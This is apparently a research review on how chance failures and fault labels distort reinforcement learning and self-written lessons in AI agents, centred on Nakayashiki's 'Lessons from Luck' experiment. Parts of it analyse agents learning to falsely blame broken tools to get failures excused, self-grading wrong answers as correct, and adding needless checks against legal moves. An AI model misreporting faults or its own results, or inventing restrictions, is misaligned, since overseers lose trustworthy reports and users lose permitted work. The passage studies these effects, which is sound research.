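Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, score crashes and endless loops caused by the agent as failures, and exclude only faults that the server reports as its own. They acknowledge that these reports can be wrong. Training becomes too lenient if the server reports a crash the agent caused as its own fault, and too harsh if it reports its own crash as the agent's. They did not record how many runs they excluded.

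Developers disagree more about runs that exhaust their time or budget. *Orchard* (2026) excludes them. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* warns against this, because the agent in such runs is often stuck in a loop. If the trainer discards these runs, it never penalises the agent for looping, and the agent may loop more often.

A score of zero can also be wrong. In early training for *SWE-Master*, about 20% of runs exceeded their limits, and about 24% of those had already solved the problem but not submitted the solution. Giving zero to every run that exceeded its limits made the average reward fall and training eventually collapse. *SWE-Master* now submits whatever the agent has written and gives half the normal reward if it passes, so that the reward reflects the work but still discourages delay.

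To handle tests that fail at random, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* describes running each test 50 times and removing tasks with inconsistent results. This will almost certainly catch a test that fails 10% of the time, but one that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of passing all 50 runs. Removing a task in advance is safer than dropping failed runs afterwards, because it cannot bias training toward one action over another within that task.

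*Let It Flow* (2025) trains a model to imitate recorded runs but excludes steps that ended in errors or timeouts, so the model does not learn to copy them. This makes sense for a malformed command, but it also excludes sensible steps that timed out because a server was slow.

An audit in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* found that about 16% of early runs had at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The developers had first blamed their learning algorithm and put considerable effort into adjusting it. Repairing the sandbox cut the error rate to below 2% and made training collapses about ten times rarer.

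One of the faults reversed the test results on 6% to 7% of samples. If such reversals are random, they shrink the average difference between good and bad actions by about 13% but leave its direction unchanged. Dropping outage runs could make the worse action look better, because the error always favours the same action.

Pu and colleagues report a similar improvement. Their earlier runs stalled at about 47% of tasks completed, and comparable runs reached 73% to 74% after the team stabilised the environment. They cannot say how much of the improvement came from excluding faulty runs. The KAT-Coder gains came from repairs. These results are strong evidence for fixing the environment, but they do not measure the effect of the labels alone.

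### When early bad luck ends a good option

A mistaken penalty can also stop the agent from collecting the evidence that would show the penalty was wrong. In 2001, the organisation researchers Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

Suppose an agent has a familiar tool that succeeds in 50% of tasks and tries a new one that succeeds in 60%. It abandons the new tool for good once the tool's failures outnumber its successes. The chance that it eventually gives up the better tool is 0.4/0.6, or two in three, and it often does so after a single failure.

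The opposite error, overrating a poor option, tends to correct itself. If the new tool succeeds in only 40% of tasks, a few early successes may keep the agent using it, but with continued use its failures will eventually outnumber its successes. The agent stops learning about options it avoids, so the mistakes that last are mostly unfair rejections.

Labelling a failed run as a shock and excluding it from training can help or hurt an agent that is learning whether to use a new tool. If the new tool fails because the whole network is down, the old one would have failed too, so excluding the run keeps the agent from learning to avoid a good tool because of bad luck. But if the new tool fails more often than the old one on a poor network, excluding those runs hides a real weakness.

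Reinforcement learning usually makes an action rarer after it fails through bad luck but doesn't rule it out, which weakens the hot stove effect. Keeping the agent's choices varied should weaken it further. Pu and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model kept choices varied late in training. The agent trained with the penalty completed 87.3% of development tasks, compared with 81.6% without it. They trained only one agent each way and did not study the hot stove effect, so this is indirect support.

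### Does excusing faults reward false excuses?

If a trainer excludes any run in which the agent reports a broken tool, the agent may learn to report working tools as broken. This is an inference from how training works, and none of the studies above measured it.

Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and half the runs in a group pass. An honest failure is then 0.5 below the baseline, while an excused run has no effect on training. Training makes honest failure less likely, and some of the lost probability can shift to false excuses, even though the trainer never rewards them directly. Looping may become more common in the same way when the trainer discards runs that exceed their limits.

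Occasional checks may not be enough to deter false reports. If the trainer catches one false report in five and scores it as an ordinary failure, a false report lowers the agent's score by 0.1 on average, while admitting the failure lowers it by 0.5. To make the average penalties equal, the trainer would have to score each false report it catches 2.5 below the baseline.

Related loopholes have appeared in practice. *iCoder-27B* reports that a program for testing chip designs could stop early without giving a verdict. Treating the lack of a failure message as success rewarded designs whose tests had never finished, so the developers now require an explicit pass. The role-switching experiment also showed that language models have some tendency to blame outside causes when they play the agent, so training would not have to create this behaviour from nothing.

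Counting every failed run against the agent, whatever the cause, creates a different problem, because repeated penalties for outside faults would teach it to hide them or guess. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a robot's vision service went offline and the agent correctly reported this, but the program graded the run as a failure. The researchers now treat any run with a connection error in the vision service as inconclusive, whatever its outcome.

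Their rule depends on a recorded error, so an agent cannot get a failure excused just by claiming a fault. It also matters that the rule covers successes as well as failures, because dropping only failures can inflate the measured success rate. If faults strike 20% of runs without affecting a 50% success rate, and the trainer drops only the failures among them, the measured rate will be about 56%.

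A trainer can also teach accurate reporting directly by breaking a tool in some runs but not others. Because the trainer knows which runs had the fault, a program can reward correct reports and penalise false ones, separately from the task's score.

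## Do agents that write their own lessons learn from luck?

An agent can also learn from a failure without changing its model's parameters. After a run, a language model writes a short lesson, and a program adds it to the agent's instructions for later runs. Reinforcement learning averages over many runs, so some of the luck cancels out, but a single unlucky run can produce a misleading written lesson.

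### How a verdict becomes a lesson

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) described an early version of this method. An agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model reads both and writes down what went wrong and what to try instead. The agent keeps its latest lessons, usually one to three, and reads them before trying again. Agents using this method completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks within 12 rounds of attempts.

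*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) carries lessons from one task to the next. After each run, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. If the run is judged a success, the model that writes the lessons looks for strategies worth repeating. If it is judged a failure, that model is instructed to work out why the run failed and how to prevent that. Before a new task, the program retrieves lessons from the most similar past tasks. On a set of web-browsing tasks, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%.

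So the verdict determines what kind of lesson the model looks for. If the database agent skips the copy and no outage follows, the verdict is success, and the model may record skipping the copy as an efficient strategy. If a sound decision fails by chance, the model has to explain a failure the agent didn't cause.

In ReasoningBank, the judge's verdict matched the true result in 72.7% of the runs that Ouyang and colleagues checked. When they flipped verdicts at random to vary the judge's accuracy, the agent's success changed little between 70% and 90% accuracy. This suggests that the agent can tolerate random errors by the judge, but it doesn't address luck, because even a perfect judge would record a reckless run that ended well as a success.

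### An experiment with assigned luck

In *Lessons from Luck* (October 2026), Nakayashiki measured the effect of luck by choosing the outcomes. The experiment used 256 invented "worlds", each a routine task such as exporting data or sending invoices. In every world, two tools did the same job at the same cost. One had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs and the other in 50% to 70%. The gap was too large for one more success or failure to change which tool was better.

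Each trial had three steps:

1. A scripted agent read the log of past runs and called one of the tools. The experiment assigned either a success or a temporary error.
2. A language model wrote a lesson from that run, following ReasoningBank's instructions almost word for word.
3. A new session of the same model, the "reader", received the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item. It then named the tool it would call first in the next run.

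The memory item could be the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same decision with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact about the task, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool. Eleven model endpoints (models as served by a particular provider) gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting the answers.

The table shows how often readers chose the worse tool after a run in which the agent had sensibly used the better one:

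| Result of the previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Chance failure | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Success | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Some readers might avoid a tool simply because it has just failed. The irrelevant note was used to measure that reaction, and with it the failure raised the rate by only 0.3 percentage points. With the lesson, the failure raised the rate by 11.5 points. The effect of the outcome was therefore 11.2 points larger for readers who had the lesson (interaction +0.112, 95% confidence interval 0.097 to 0.126).

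The lesson misled readers only when it accompanied a report of the failure. When the same lesson followed a reported success, readers chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. The experiment can't show whether the lesson's advice misled readers or whether reading about the failure a second time was enough.

The interaction was +0.042 in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. It was +0.181 in the other half, where the log contained only the counts.

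Only the first figure represents clear errors. If failures are independent, the better tool is still the best choice after a failure. If the prompt doesn't say they are independent, a reader could suspect that the tool has broken. If the tools succeed 84% and 60% of the time, switching makes sense when there is at least a 29% chance that the better tool has stopped working altogether. The prompt described both tools as operational that day, so such a strong suspicion would be hard to justify, but it would not be irrational.

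In both halves, the lesson gave the reader no new observations. But the prompt told readers only that their memory came from earlier runs of the task, so they may have assumed that the lesson was based on more than a single failure.

### Why some models were misled

The rates behind the average vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions shown above. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 5% of worlds after a chance failure, and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. The rates for the other six models ranged from 10.5% for Grok 4.7 to 39.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model read only its own lessons, so these figures do not show whether a model wrote worse lessons or read them less carefully.

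Some of the misleading lessons contained reasonable advice. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. The reader applied this to a new run and started with the worse tool, although nothing had failed yet. Claude Opus 5.5 instead called one failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and recommended keeping the better tool.

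Searching lessons for the name of the worse tool would not have identified the harmful ones. Opus named that tool in 67% of the lessons it wrote after a chance failure but was never misled, and Grok was misled even though none of its lessons after a chance failure named the tool. Testing whether a model obeys planted orders would also have missed harmful lessons. Kimi K3 ignored the unexplained order to use the worse tool all 1,024 times, but its own lessons led it to that tool in 12.5% of worlds.

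### Lucky successes

Nakayashiki also tested the opposite case, in which the scripted agent chose the worse tool and it happened to work. The interaction was only +0.002. Readers chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson and 0.3% when given the irrelevant note.

This does not show that lucky successes are harmless. The interaction measures only harm that depends on the outcome, so a lesson that was equally harmful after success and failure would not affect it. Readers also had a log showing that the lucky tool was worse, and real agents often lack such a log. The scripted agent gave no reason for its poor choice, so the lesson's writer had no argument to repeat. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

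In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found a lucky success that did spread. Their agents had to look up distances on a map website that sometimes failed to load. Some agents instead estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass, so the agents saved the method to memory. The earlier they saved it, the more often later runs retrieved the method.

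Ye and colleagues gave the model that wrote the lessons the true result of every run, so mistakes in judging the runs did not cause these results. They also found that ReasoningBank's benefit depended on task order. On web tasks in their usual order, which starts with easier ones, it raised success by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. In shuffled orders, success fell by 4.5 points. Unclear tasks explain part of this loss, because giving the lesson-writing model more information recovered 31% of it.

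### Changing the instructions for writing lessons

Nakayashiki tested two remedies. One was a three-sentence note asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given only what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it was unsound. The other replaced the separate success and failure instructions with a single one that let the writer say that nothing needed to change.

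After a chance failure, the note lowered the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%, and the single instruction lowered it to 3.1%. The results for the six models that the original lessons misled most were:

| Model | Original instructions | With the note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
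| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

The published plan counted a remedy as effective only if it reduced both the interaction and the gap between the lesson and the irrelevant note after a chance failure, with 95% confidence intervals for both reductions that excluded zero. Both remedies, the note and the single instruction, met this rule on average. Of the six models, the note did not meet it for Qwen, Mistral and Kimi, and the single instruction did not meet it for Mistral. The single instruction made two changes at once, so the results do not show which one helped.

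The remedies might also prevent useful learning. Every failure in the experiment was temporary, and the better tool stayed better after it failed. If that tool had broken permanently, either remedy could have led the agent to keep using it. A fair test would include both temporary and permanent failures, and count how often the agent abandons the better tool after a temporary failure and how often it keeps using a broken one.

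The study covers one lesson, read once, in a choice between two tools. The reader named the tools but never ran them. The study does not show how often real agents face such choices, or whether the effect grows or shrinks as lessons accumulate.

### When agents build on their own errors

Related studies suggest that errors in memory can accumulate. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), models graded their own answers to factual questions before storing them. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. In later runs, the models treated these answers as successes to imitate.

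In a simple model from the same paper, wrong answers saved to memory lead to more wrong answers. Suppose an agent gets 40% of tasks wrong when its memory is clean, and its grader accepts 40% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. About 23% of the answers it trusts will then be wrong. If each percentage point of wrong answers in memory raises the agent's error rate by 0.4 percentage points, the error rate eventually settles at 54%, with 34% of trusted answers wrong. Asadolahi and colleagues measured a similar effect of memory on errors, 0.38, in an agent that writes database queries.

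A stronger grader helped little because its mistakes resembled the original grader's. Regrading with GPT-5.4 raised the correlation between stored scores and the truth from 0.22 to 0.32, while checking answers against retrieved evidence raised it to 0.81. Memory was still useful overall. The database agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory, and 56.9% when a separate check lowered suspicious scores.

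Wrong diagnoses can also persist when the correct information is in front of the agent. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old Reflexion runs by GPT-3.5 and found 16 household tasks in which the agent kept writing nearly the same lesson. None of the 121 lessons named the object the agent was supposed to handle, although every attempt began with a correct statement of the task. With its memory erased, the agent solved two of these tasks at the first attempt, instead of the seventh and eighth. It still did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts, so bad lessons were not the only obstacle. Replacing the agent's self-diagnosis with a list of the actions that had failed put the right object in 86% of lessons, but the agent solved only three tasks.

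Some systems also let a model rewrite the agent's prompts, tools and safety checks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Guardrails*, gave models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal. In some records, a player happened to return to the same square. The models added a check against this legal move in 15 of 60 trials, 11 of them by GLM-5.1. They never did so when the records lacked a suggestive pattern.

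The instructions had described the games as failures. The false fixes disappeared when Wang and colleagues used neutral wording or stated that the list of rules was complete. This supports Nakayashiki's untested suggestion that ReasoningBank's failure instruction encourages unnecessary changes. But neutral wording was not enough when models could add checks over several rounds. After four rounds, 11 of 60 systems contained the useless check, which stayed because it did no measurable harm. When the model had to cite a real failure that each new check would have prevented, the useless check was kept out and the useful fixes were still accepted.

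A lucky test can also make a useless revision look like an improvement. In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly revise the prompts and tools of another that controlled a simulated robot. When they accepted every revision, success on the training tasks fell from 42% to 38% in ten rounds. They then kept a revision only if it beat the current version on the same tasks. With five runs per test, only one revision passed in 30 rounds, by raising the score from one success to two. The final system's success rate on new tasks was 47%, below the original's 51%. With 100 runs per test, the final system reached 67%.

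Agents can also use repeated runs when writing lessons. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two models each attempted a task twice, a third compared the four runs and proposed lessons, and the first two had to approve each lesson. Human reviewers found that 5% of the stored lessons endorsed a mistake, compared with 16% for ReasoningBank and 11% for a version of ReasoningBank that also compared four runs. The approval step rejected 88% of incorrect lessons, but also 18% of correct ones.

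Four runs can reveal a tool that fails often, but they are likely to miss a rare risk. Four migrations without a copy of the data have only a 4% chance of including an outage, so all four would usually look like successes. To write the right lesson, the model needs the outage rate and an estimate of the harm from losing the data.
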